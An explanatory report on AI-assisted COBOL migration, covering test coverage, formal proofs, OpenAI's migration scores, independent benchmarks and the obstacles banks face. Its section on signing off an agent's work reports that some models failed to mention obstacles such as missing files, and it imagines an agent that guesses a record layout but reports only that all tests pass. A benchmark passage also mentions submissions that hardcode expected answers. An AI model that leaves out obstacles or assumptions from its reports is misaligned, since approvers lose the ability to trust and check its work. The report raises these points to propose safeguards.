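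A follow-up study by Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, measured how much such testing misses. They used a new way of generating tests on a program of 33,429 lines, and their 849 tests covered 78.1% of its branches. After they found and fixed 61 faults in the Java, the two versions agreed on every test. They then planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, and the tests caught 47.6% of them. The table shows some of the results for faults in code that the tests reached.

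| Planted fault | Faults reached | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to another paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Changed comparison operator | 43 | 22 |
| Wrong position in a REDEFINES field | 19 | 6 |
| Wrong sign in a packed decimal | 37 | 6 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 |

The tests were good at finding missing steps but poor at finding wrong amounts, a serious weakness for a bank. Ferenczi and colleagues explain that the tests rarely used values near a boundary. For many simulated files, the software also checked only that the program wrote something, not what it wrote. The rounding faults should be among the easier ones to catch, because truncation and rounding give different results for about half of ordinary amounts. A few realistic prices for each calculation would expose most such errors if the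 software compared the amounts. The study also left out runs that ended in an error, and it used GnuCOBOL on an ordinary computer, where differences between EBCDIC and ASCII could go unnoticed.

Symbolic execution can find some boundary values directly. It treats the input as unknown and solves for values that send the program down each possible path. Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it in *SEDCoT* to test translations from COBOL to C. Loops can create too many paths to explore, and some arithmetic is too hard for the solver, so they added tests written by a language model. They also reduced each input that kept failing to the smallest one that still failed. Sometimes that was an empty input, which pointed to a difference in starting values. GnuCOBOL fills variables with defaults when a program starts, and a C program may not.

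### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every input. IronProof, Blain's tool, converts a COBOL program and its Python translation into formulas, then uses a solver to search for an input that makes their outputs differ. If no such input exists within the stated range, the tool has proved the two sets of formulas equivalent. IronProof finds the error in the tax brackets even if nobody thinks to test 191,950.

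However, the formulas may not describe COBOL accurately. Blain took 49 programs that an earlier version of the tool had proved equivalent and compared their actual results with GnuCOBOL's. At least one value differed in 24 of them, mainly because of truncation. The formulas gave numbers unlimited precision, so in the sales tax example the stored tax would be 1.449275, while COBOL keeps 1.44. Blain plans to make the formulas more accurate by adding field sizes.

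The method also has limited reach. The current version proved 606 of 2,345 programs equivalent, but most of those programs take no input, so a single test run would check them just as well. Only 14 of the proofs cover an input that affects a proved result. The tool can't yet handle most loops, files or database queries, and it could not fully model any of the 75 programs in two public collections of business software. Froimovich and colleagues note that no method can decide equivalence for every possible pair of programs. Proof is most promising for small, important calculations such as interest and tax, with tests for the rest of the system.

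### JOBOL

A translation can pass every behavioural test and still be a poor program to own. Programmers call Java that keeps the structure of the original COBOL "JOBOL". Semantic Designs' *A COBOL Migration you do NOT want* shows an example produced by a line-by-line translator:

`multiply(1000, V9Comp010).to(V9Comp014V4);`

This is valid Java that multiplies one variable by 1,000 and stores the result in another. A Java programmer would normally write something like `total = quantity * 1000`. The translated line imitates a COBOL statement, and its variable names describe digit counts instead of what the numbers mean. Semantic Designs sells competing migration tools, but independent accounts describe the same problem. In TechTarget's *COBOL programming skills gap thwarts modernization to Java*, analyst Jason Bloomberg says even very senior developers would struggle with such code, and a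 company would still have to train people in COBOL.

At The New York Times, the Java developers didn't know the COBOL conventions in the translated code, the COBOL developers were not yet proficient in Java, and few applicants wanted to work on the system. The managers had expected higher maintenance costs but chose automatic translation because its estimated cost was less than a tenth of the cost of an earlier, failed attempt to redevelop the system.

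Keeping the old structure also makes a migration easier to check. The translator in the Locksmith Loop turns each COBOL paragraph into one Java method, so the software can compare which paragraphs ran in each version. A thorough redesign would remove that correspondence and leave only the final results to compare.

One solution is to migrate in two stages, as Ferenczi and colleagues recommend, and use the tests from the first stage to check the redesign. IBM's tool starts with the design instead. According to Froimovich and colleagues, it proposes a set of Java classes for a developer to review, then translates the code into them one method at a time. Language models may make either approach cheaper, since they can write more natural code than rule-based translators. But a test that grades only results, as OpenAI's migration test does, gives clean Java and JOBOL the same score.

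## OpenAI's COBOL migration test and the outside evidence

In OpenAI's migration test, a model has to rewrite an existing COBOL program in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. OpenAI then runs the new program against tests that the model never saw. Some of these compare its observable output with the original program's, according to DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT artık eski yazılımları modern hale getirebiliyor*. Engadget reports that the model has to preserve details such as how the original program treats surplus decimal digits and missing records.

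A migration counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test, which is a sensible standard for software that handles financial transactions. A program that gets 29 cases right and one wrong scores zero, the same as a program that doesn't compile.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI released the set-up for MultiLangBench but not the COBOL programs or their tests. Press accounts don't give the number of programs, their length or their origin. They also leave out the number of tests per program, the tools the model had and whether it could run the original COBOL while it worked. Running the original would help a good deal, because the model could try its own inputs on both programs and fix any differences before submitting, instead of having to work out every result from the source code.

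The scores allow a rough guess at the size of the test. If each model tried the same set of migrations once, and its score is the share it got right, the smallest set that can produce 5.4%, 86.6% and 97.9% after rounding is 239 migrations. If every program was also migrated to all five languages, the smallest set is 335 migrations, or 67 programs. The number of programs could be lower if OpenAI ran each migration several times.

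The length of the programs may matter more than their number. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents modernise whole software projects and hidden tests check the results. The four agents tested passed an average of 91.3% of the tests on projects under 10,000 lines, but 15.3% on projects over 50,000. Current models would surely do better than those early-2026 agents, but success probably still falls with length, so a score of 97.9% would be far less impressive on programs of 200 lines than on programs of 20,000.

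Where the programs come from also affects how hard they are to migrate. To compare a migration with the original, OpenAI needs COBOL that runs, which rules out much public COBOL. *COBOL-Coder* collected 40,829 distinct COBOL files from GitHub and used GPT-4o to repair the ones that didn't compile, with up to three attempts at each. About 23% of the files never compiled. One common reason is a missing copybook, a file of shared declarations that the compiler inserts into a program. Programs that run on their own are likely to be easier to migrate than a bank's code, which relies on many copybooks.

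Outsiders also don't know how thorough the hidden tests are. Ferenczi and colleagues say that test data for COBOL migrations often leaves out rare cases. If OpenAI's tests do too, some of the migrations it counts as correct may contain errors.

### The scores and their baseline

| Model | Reasoning effort | Migrations that passed every test | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 5.4% | Baseline |
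| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 86.6% | 39% lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Higher | 97.9% | Not stated |

*OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (Online Tech Tips, 2026) points out that the 39% saving applies only to OpenAI's own run, because OpenAI has not published the token counts or the number of tool calls. If the figure is right, the cost of each correct migration fell about 26-fold, since each attempt cost less and far fewer failed.

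The baseline is GPT-5.6 Sol, the June model, not GPT-6 Sol, and its effort setting is uncertain. Several reports put its 5.4% score next to GPT-6.1 Sol's low-effort score, which suggests that both models ran at low effort, but Online Tech Tips lists GPT-5.6 Sol's setting as unspecified. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate fell from 13.4% to 2.1% with more effort, so GPT-5.6 Sol might also have scored well above 5.4% at a higher setting.

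IT之家 describes 97.9% as close to the test's ceiling. A later model can gain at most 2.1 percentage points, so OpenAI will need harder programs to measure further progress.

### How all-tests-pass scoring changes a number

Under all-tests-pass scoring, a small change in reliability can produce a large change in the score. Suppose a program has *n* tests, and a model passes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

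share of programs correct = *p*ⁿ

OpenAI has not disclosed the number of tests per program. If each program had 30 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.4% would mean that it passed about 90.7% of individual tests, because 0.907 to the power of 30 is about 0.054. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 97.9% would mean that it passed about 99.93%. The table gives the pass rate on individual tests for three possible numbers of tests per program.

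| Reported score | 10 tests per program | 30 tests per program | 100 tests per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 74.7% | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| 86.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.86% |
| 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.93% | 99.98% |

A rise from 90.7% to 99.5% is a large improvement, though it looks much less dramatic than one from 5.4% to 86.6%. Failures become about 19 times rarer, falling from roughly one test in 11 to one in 200, and a programmer who has to find and fix the errors would notice the difference.

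The assumption of independence is less realistic. A translation that rounds an amount where the COBOL program truncates it will probably fail several tests that depend on that amount, and one that misreads the input file may fail every test.

If failures can be correlated, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.4%, with 30 tests per program, is compatible with an average pass rate on individual tests anywhere from 5.4% to 96.8%. The average is 5.4% if every faulty translation fails all its tests, and 96.8% if each fails just one. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 97.9% is compatible only with an average from 97.9% to 99.93%, so that model passed nearly all the individual tests, whatever the pattern of failures.

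Correlated failures do occur in practice. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) tested translations of COBOL programs averaging about 1,200 lines, taken from a suite that NIST, the US standards institute, uses to check COBOL compilers. When the software followed a fixed sequence of steps, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 96.9% of individual tests, and 91.0% of its translations passed every test.

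Those failures were concentrated in a few translations, which failed about a third of their tests on average. If the failures had been independent, only 39% of programs with 30 tests would have been fully correct. The worst runs averaged only about one percentage point below the overall result, which suggests that the same programs failed tests each time.

One recurring mistake might therefore explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. A model that made a small formatting error in the output of nearly every program would score close to zero, and would score very well once training corrected the error. OpenAI could test this explanation by also publishing the average pass rate on individual tests.

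### Why writing COBOL scores lower than translating it

GPT-6 Astra passed 72.1% of the tests when it wrote a database engine in COBOL, while GPT-6.1 Sol got 97.9% of the migrations right. The difference in models is unlikely to explain the gap, since Astra is OpenAI's more capable model. The scoring rules don't explain it either, because the migration test is stricter. A model that passed 87.4% of independent tests, Astra's average across the 20 languages, would pass every test for only about 2% of programs with 30 tests each.

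The main difference between the tests is that Astra had to write a large program in COBOL for the SQLite test, while GPT-6.1 Sol only had to read COBOL for the migration test and wrote in languages with a lot of public code.

*COBOL-Coder* includes an experiment on this difference. The researchers made 143 pairs of short programs, one in COBOL and one in Java, and asked each model to translate in both directions. A translation counted only if it passed all its tests.

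| Model | COBOL to Java (% correct) | Java to COBOL (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 89.5 | 3.9 |
| COBOL-Coder-14B | 83.9 | 34.9 |

Both directions used the same exercises and scoring rule, so GPT-4o's 83-percentage-point gap comes from the direction of translation. The model's main difficulty was writing valid COBOL. Only 4.4% of its COBOL translations compiled, compared with 97.2% of its Java translations. About half of the COBOL programs that compiled also passed their tests.

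GPT-4o had done better on COBOLEval, where it wrote COBOL from a plain description and 41.8% of its programs compiled. The Java source may have led it to write Java-like COBOL, much as a Python solution had made GPT-5's Cangjie code worse.

The COBOL-to-Java scores probably overstate how well the models understood the COBOL. The exercises come from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems with published Java solutions, so a model could recognise a problem and recall the answer. Language models also drafted the COBOL versions and people corrected them, so the code is probably tidier than a program that dozens of programmers have patched over 40 years.

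### From COBOLEval to harder tests

*Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, published in March 2024, reported a score of 8.9% for GPT-4 on COBOLEval. In the *COBOL-Coder* experiments two years later, GPT-4 solved 15.8% of the same exercises. The difference presumably comes from the prompt, the compiler or the version of GPT-4. This gap is a reason to give little weight to small differences between published scores.

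The larger COBOL-Coder model, which has 14 billion parameters, solved 49.3% of COBOLEval after being trained on COBOL. It solved only two of the 46 harder tasks in COBOLCodeBench, which include financial calculations and reports, and GPT-4o solved none. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are now old and both benchmarks test writing COBOL rather than migrating it.

### Independent tests of migration

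The closest independent counterpart to OpenAI's test is Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026). A model works in a sandbox without internet access, and Vals AI grades its program with hidden tests. Before grading, a checker gives a score of zero to any submission that wraps the original program, copies reference files or hardcodes the expected answers. Press accounts don't mention whether OpenAI's test has a similar safeguard.

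One part of the benchmark has 30 open-source programs in modern languages, and the model must rewrite each in four other languages. In another part, the model must translate ten COBOL programs into Java. Some of these are open-source and others are synthetic business systems, and they involve file formats, batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

Vals AI lists an overall score and a score for the modern languages, each the average share of hidden tests passed. The COBOL column is calculated from these two scores. Because the 40 programs have equal weight, the COBOL score equals four times the overall score minus three times the modern-language score.

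| Model | Overall (%) | Modern languages (%) | COBOL to Java (%) | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 47.2 | 70 | $24.54 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 57.2 | 52.9 | 70 | $15.68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1 | 63.5 | 70 | $6.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68 | $44.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 40 | $112.10 |

The three Sol models have the same COBOL score, although GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by at least 81 percentage points in OpenAI's own test. GPT-6.1 Sol clearly leads in the modern languages, and about two-thirds of its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol came between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also cost 73% less per test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's report of lower costs.

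Suspiciously many models score 70% on COBOL. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 also do, though they score only 35% to 37% in the modern languages, well below the three Sol models. With ten programs, the most likely explanation is that these models passed nearly every test for seven and none for the other three, perhaps because of faults in the tests. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised test suites.

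The COBOL part therefore can't rank the strongest models, but it casts doubt on the 5.4% as a measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's general ability. If the model really migrated seven of ten COBOL programs almost perfectly, something about OpenAI's test made it fail so often. OpenAI's programs may have been harder, the effort setting or budget lower, or the tests stricter about some detail that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing.

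Vals AI's results also show how much OpenAI's rule that every test must pass can change a ranking. Each modern-language migration has roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of them on 89 of the 120 migrations but fully reproduced no programs. Claude Fable 5 had a lower average but fully reproduced six. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have scored 5% and Astra zero.

Lwin and Kumar provide further evidence that models older than GPT-5.6 Sol could already migrate some COBOL well. They tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and between 87% and 94% of each model's translations passed every test. However, the NIST programs are public, and they were written to test features of the language, so they contain few of the hidden business rules that make real migrations difficult. Lwin also has a link to Astrio, the company that hosts the project's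 code.

They also compared the fixed sequence of steps with one in which the model chose its own next step. Giving the model control raised the share of fully correct translations by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points but used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. OpenAI has not described how its own test organises the work. A difference of a few points would hardly matter beside a rise of 81 points, but it could matter when comparing two models that both score above 95%.

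Blain reports a much worse result from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 94 COBOL programs into Python, and Blain counts 54 of the translations (57%) as failures. In 38 of those, the solver found an input that gave different results. The tool couldn't verify the other 16. Some of the 38 may be false alarms, because the tool's formulas ignore truncation and might flag a translation that truncates correctly. The model also had to fit its answer into a single function of at most 2,048 tokens. Blain developed IronProof and has a financial interest in the result.

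Factory's *Legacy Bench* uses hidden tests to evaluate agents on old programming languages. COBOL makes up 46% of the benchmark, in areas such as payroll, insurance claims and telephone billing. The tasks include fixing bugs and writing new code as well as migration. Factory reports that the best of 12 combinations of model and agent scored 42.5%, but this result is best treated as a lead for further investigation because Factory sells one of the agents, Droid. The models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than GPT-5.6 Sol. Factory has released ten sample tasks, so outsiders can at least see what kind of work the benchmark covers.

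The independent results make a high score for GPT-6.1 Sol on self-contained COBOL programs quite believable. They give much less support to the idea that earlier models could hardly migrate COBOL.

### Whether anyone has reproduced the figures

Nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the migration scores when Online Tech Tips checked on 24 October 2026. The outlets that published the scores, including Exame and Playtech, all repeat OpenAI's figures, so their reports add no independent evidence.

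Researchers could run a similar test without OpenAI's programs. They could run open-source COBOL programs of various lengths in GnuCOBOL, save the results as hidden tests, and have GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol migrate the programs at the same effort settings. Reporting both the average pass rate and the share of perfect migrations would show whether the models differ in ability or whether the scoring rule creates the gap. If GPT-5.6 Sol again scored near 5%, OpenAI's comparison would look much more general. If it scored near 70%, the low baseline would probably be specific to OpenAI's test.

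## What stands between a passed test and a replaced banking system

Moving a bank's systems off COBOL can cost anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TuttoTech's account of OpenAI's post. GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts at Vals AI's migration tasks cost $6.51 each on average. Put together, the two figures suggest that better models will soon make old systems cheap to replace. That conclusion depends on four premises:

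- Translating the code is the main cost.
- A model that can migrate single programs can migrate a whole system.
- A bank can find the errors before they do harm.
- Owners want to leave the mainframe, the type of large computer on which banks usually run COBOL.

OpenAI makes a more limited claim. In a passage quoted by Engadget, it calls the new capability useful for maintaining and modernising older systems, but adds that production software "still requires expert review and testing against the system's business rules and dependencies". Anthropic was bolder in its post *COBOL Modernization with AI* (23 February 2026), promising that teams could modernise their COBOL in "quarters instead of years".

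### Where the figures for COBOL's reach come from

OpenAI cites three statistics that appear in many articles about COBOL. The language supports over 40% of online banking systems, 80% of in-person credit card transactions and 95% of ATM transactions. Engadget misreported the first as 40% of the world's banks. A bank runs many systems, so you can't work out the share of banks from the share of systems. If every bank ran ten systems and four of them used COBOL, 40% of systems would use COBOL, but so would 100% of banks.

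DonanımHaber attributes the statistics to IBM, but IBM took them from elsewhere. An IBM page by China and Goodwin (2024) gives all three, and its footnote cites a PCMag column from December 2023. In *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?*, the banking commentator Chris Skinner (2024) says the column relied on a 2022 report in a little-known science journal. TechRadar's *The programming language that doesn’t want to die* credits the same numbers to Reuters, probably meaning the agency's April 2017 article on ageing COBOL programmers. Skinner recalls using the 43% figure at about that time. That figure is therefore probably at least nine years old, and its meaning has changed since.

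| Where the figure appears | Date | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, as cited by TechRadar | Probably 2017 | US banking systems (43%) |
| Skinner's own earlier writing | About 2017 | The global financial system (43%) |
| The journal report, as cited by Skinner | 2022 | All banking systems (43%) |
| IBM's page | 2024 | Online banking systems (over 40%) |
| Engadget | 2026 | The world's banks (40%) |

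Other details also changed as sources repeated them. The 2022 report's ATM figure covered only the United States. Anthropic includes that limit, but the coverage of OpenAI's post omits it. PCMag put the value of transactions that COBOL handles at $3 trillion a day, while IBM's page cites PCMag but gives "more than USD 3 billion", a thousand times less.

The ATM figure may date from the 1990s. Cobsolete, a blog by a critic of COBOL, traces it to a 1997 survey by the research firm DataPro. The survey had 421 participants, all mainframe users, so it could not measure how the world's banks handled ATM transactions even then. A 2021 summary on the technology site Slashdot makes the same argument. The link to the survey is plausible but unproven, since part of Cobsolete's account is guesswork. The blog's own estimate, that COBOL handles at most 40% of card payments, is no more reliable. It comes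 from dividing 10,000 mainframes by 25,000 banks, which assumes that every bank handles the same number of payments.

Estimates of the amount of COBOL vary just as much. *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of ‘Legacy’ Assets* (Woodie, 2022) reports 775 to 850 billion lines, about three times earlier estimates. Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, commissioned the study that produced this figure.

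COBOL still matters to banks. One respondent to a survey in Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago* described major core systems from the 1970s that still use it. But the percentages are too old and too vague to show how many banks need a migration or how much they would save.

### Whether translation is the main cost

Anthropic and IBM agree that writing the new code is not the main expense. Anthropic argues that modernisation stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it. In Anthropic's plan, Claude Code reads the whole codebase, traces which programs call each other, maps the data passed between them and documents what it finds. The bank's engineers choose what to migrate first and decide whether the proposed tests are sufficient. Claude Code starts translating only after these decisions, and it translates one component at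 a time.

Investors took the post as a threat to IBM, whose shares fell 13.2% that day. This was the biggest one-day drop since 18 October 2000, according to Daily Sabah's *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* attributes the worry to IBM's high margins on consulting and mainframe services, which it earns because its customers find it so hard to leave. The fall reflects investors' fears and is not evidence of what Claude Code can do. Anthropic's post doesn't name any organisation that had completed a migration this way.

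IBM replied the same day. In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026), who runs IBM's software business, argues that translating code is very different from modernising a platform. Thomas says the real work is redesigning how data is organised, replacing the software that runs the programs and keeping transactions reliable.

For example, a COBOL program might transfer $100 by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another. If the machine fails between the two steps, CICS, IBM's transaction management software, works with the database to undo the subtraction. Because those products handle the recovery, even a perfect translation of the COBOL program would not include it. Other platforms can also protect transactions, but the migration team has to choose one, connect the new program to it, and test what happens after a failure.

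IBM has an obvious interest in this argument. Its mainframe revenue grew 67% in the last quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS. But it has also promoted translation itself. In a 2023 Fortune article, IBM's chief research scientist, Ruchir Puri, explained how banks could use its AI tool to convert millions of lines of COBOL to Java. Thomas also questions whether a bank should let critical transactions depend on an outside AI provider. This objection is weaker, because a bank that uses Claude Code to write a Java program doesn't need Claude to run it.

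The costs of real projects mostly support the view that translation is a small part of the total. Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core banking platform, the system that keeps customers' accounts, with help from Accenture and the software company SAP. This took five years and cost more than A$1 billion (about $750 million), according to the Reuters text in Firstpost's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT cowboys ride into sunset*. SAP sells ready-made banking software, so Commonwealth probably translated little of its old code, in which case cheaper translation would have saved it very little.

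Commonwealth was also a comparatively easy case. Naked Capitalism's *Business Press Waking Up to Bank Legacy IT Risk* (2017) called it the only success story so far and noted that JPMorgan and Bank of America were three times its size. Those two banks had also gone through more mergers, and each merger can leave a bank with more systems to connect.

Royal Bank of Scotland planned to spend £750 million on a new core processing engine after a serious failure in 2012. According to Skinner's *What a load of COBOLx* (2017), the bank's chief executive later admitted that it still had more than 3,000 systems and applications to reduce. Replacing a bank's core system therefore leaves much other software to deal with.

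Testing took up so much of the New York Times migration that finishing everything else instantly would have shortened the project by only 20% to 30%.

AI can speed up testing and analysis too, so the savings could be larger than that. Thomas reports that a social insurance organisation used IBM's AI tool to find redundant COBOL code in about 30 minutes instead of eight hours, a reduction of up to 94%. But this is one task, in an example IBM selected. If that task had been 5% of a project's cost, speeding it up would have saved less than 5% of the total.

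### From one program to a whole system

Tests of single programs are worth taking seriously because a system's behavior depends on its programs. If every translated program gave the same results as the original for every input, and all the programs ran in the same order on the same data, the system would behave the same. A real migration rarely meets all these conditions. The scheduling fault at The New York Times, for example, could have corrupted a file even with perfect translations.

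The number of programs is also a problem. Slashdot's *Many Businesses Still Love COBOL* reports on a 2020 Micro Focus survey in which the average application code base had 9.9 million lines, or 9,900 programs if a typical program had 1,000 lines. At GPT-6.1 Sol's best rate of 97.9%, about 208 of those translations would fail tests like OpenAI's. If faults occurred at random, an overnight run of 100 programs would have about a 12% chance of containing no faulty translation.

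An agent could then repair the 208 faulty programs, so these figures describe a first draft. But the bank would need good tests for all 9,900 programs to find the faulty ones. OpenAI had already prepared the tests for its evaluation, whereas many banks would have to create their own.

Programs can also depend on each other in ways their COBOL code doesn't show. A COBOL program on a mainframe usually refers to a file by a nickname, and a separate job script gives the file's real name, so two programs can use different nicknames for the same file. An agent that reads only the COBOL would treat the programs as unconnected, and might change the file's format for one without changing it for the other.

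Anthropic says AI can find such hidden links by tracing the data that programs share through files and databases. That seems realistic if the agent has the job scripts and database definitions as well as the source code. But the agent can't find a link to a program it doesn't have, such as one at another company that receives a file every night.

Thomas estimates that 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems outside the mainframe. Owners of those programs may be able to keep their existing computers and databases. Translating the code would then be a larger part of the job than it is for mainframe programs, so single-program tests would be a better guide to the whole migration.

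Anthropic sensibly advises teams to begin with one component that has clear boundaries and moderate complexity. This lets the team learn without risking much. But Naked Capitalism warns that the parts of a bank's software that are easiest to separate are probably not those that most urgently need replacing. A successful first project may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of replacing the central ledger, which hundreds of other programs may use.

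### Finding errors before customers do

TSB, a British bank, upgraded its computer system in April 2018 while moving a billion customer records. Many customers then couldn't get into their accounts, and others saw wrong balances or other people's accounts, DW reports. The failure shows that a bank can miss serious errors until its customers log in, though it isn't evidence about AI-written code.

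Anthropic's plan would avoid such a sudden switch by running the old and new versions of a component side by side, with the team correcting any failure while the change is still small. This is probably the best protection available, and agents make it less work because they can write the temporary software that connects the two versions.

Running two versions also creates risks. Suppose a bank has moved deposits to the new system but still calculates overdraft fees in COBOL. The COBOL program needs the customer's current balance, so the bank copies each deposit back to the old system. If a copy arrives late, the program may charge a customer who has already deposited enough money to avoid the fee. Each program works correctly, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

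Returning to the old system also gets harder with time. If the bank discovers a fault after a week, the new system contains a week of payments that the old one never processed. The team must convert those records to the old format before switching back, and few teams will have tested that conversion as carefully as the original move.

Banks must also satisfy their regulators. PYMNTS says that every change to a core banking system must be traceable, testable and explainable, and asks whether banks and regulators will trust a probabilistic model to make such changes. The model's randomness matters less than this suggests, because even if it writes a different program each time, the bank chooses one, which people can read and test like any other code. Traceability is harder, because the bank has to record why each rule in the new program is there. An agent can link each new function to the COBOL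 paragraph it came from, but it can't recover the business reason for a rule if nobody wrote it down.

### Signing off an agent's work

Someone at the bank has to approve the new system. That person can't read millions of lines of code and will rely partly on the agent's own account of its work, so omissions in that account matter.

When OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, it reported that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex substantially reduced the problem. The finding doesn't show how often this would happen during a COBOL migration, and it concerns newer models than the one that scored 97.9%. But missing files are common in old COBOL systems.

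Suppose an agent can't find the copybook that describes a customer record. It infers a likely layout from the rest of the program and gives the customer's name 30 characters, but the real field has 40. The new program compiles and passes every test because no test customer has a name longer than 30 characters. The agent reports that the migration is complete and all tests pass. That may be true, but the person who approves the program doesn't know that the agent guessed the record's layout.

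The bank can guard against this by collecting its own evidence:

- Before the agent starts, software can list every copybook, file and outside program that the COBOL names, and check that each one is available.
- The harness can record every failed command and skipped test, so a reviewer can compare that record with the agent's summary.
- The agent can keep a list of its assumptions, and a person who knows the business can accept or reject each one.
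- A separate team can run the final tests on a clean computer, with some tests that the agent has never seen.

The last two matter most to a bank. A log can show that a file was missing, but only someone who knows the business can judge whether the agent's replacement is acceptable. A bank that uses the models through the API may not get the instructions OpenAI added to Codex, so it may have to write and test its own.

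Supervising an agent takes a lot of work even when it reports everything. Oreskovic (2026), in *IBM gets the Anthropic treatment*, compares supervision to babysitting a toddler. At 200 lines an hour, reviewers would need 49,500 hours to read 9.9 million lines of code, or about 30 years of one person's working time. At $100 an hour, the rate Reuters gave in 2017 for experienced COBOL programmers, the reading would cost about $5 million, which is small compared with Commonwealth's bill. The shortage of people who know both COBOL and the bank's rules is likely to be a bigger obstacle than their pay.

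### Whether owners want to leave

Ivey Business Journal's *Don't Blame Your Mainframe* divides mainframe owners into three groups. The first is loyal to the mainframe and wants to modernise its software. The second wants to move some parts of the business elsewhere but keep the mainframe for the rest. The third has committed to leaving the mainframe completely by 2030 or 2035.

There are strong reasons to replace old systems. One software executive told the journal that adding a single digit to the company's product codes had cost $6 million. Old systems also take money from other projects. In a Brazilian survey of 51 organisations, cited by Exame, 76% spent at least 70% of their technology budgets on maintaining existing systems. Staff are also scarce. In its 2025 report, the GAO counted the Treasury's old programs among the most critical cases.

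But the executive with the $6 million digit also said that the change was faster and cheaper than modernising the whole application. A migration is expensive and, even if it goes perfectly, gives the business a system that does what the old one did. The benefits come later, when the system is easier to change. Naked Capitalism adds that managers have a reason to leave the problem to their successors.

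Many owners also value the old systems' reliability. Skinner (2017) quotes an investment bank worker who asked a senior IT manager why the bank still used technology from the 1970s and 1980s. The manager cited COBOL's stability. The newer Java systems that staff used directly sometimes failed or slowed down, but a failure in the accounting systems behind them would have been far more serious. Skinner still predicted that banks that stayed with COBOL would not survive. IBM's strong mainframe sales in 2025 suggest that many customers have stayed with it.

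In the 2020 Micro Focus survey, 70% of respondents preferred modernising their COBOL applications to replacing or retiring them. That share is probably too high for organisations in general, because Micro Focus sells COBOL modernisation tools and its respondents already used COBOL. The preference is still believable, since a company that modernises its COBOL can improve one part at a time without moving all its data.

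Cheaper migration should persuade some of these owners to leave, especially those who have wanted to but couldn't afford it. But the same models also make it easier to stay, because an agent that can explain an undocumented program, fix a bug in it and write tests reduces the need for scarce COBOL programmers, which is one of the main reasons to migrate. Thomas makes this argument for IBM, and it is more convincing than the claim that translation hardly matters. According to Ashley's *IBM vs. Anthropic* (2026), IBM already uses Anthropic's Claude as one of the models in Project Bob, its own coding tool for modernising COBOL.
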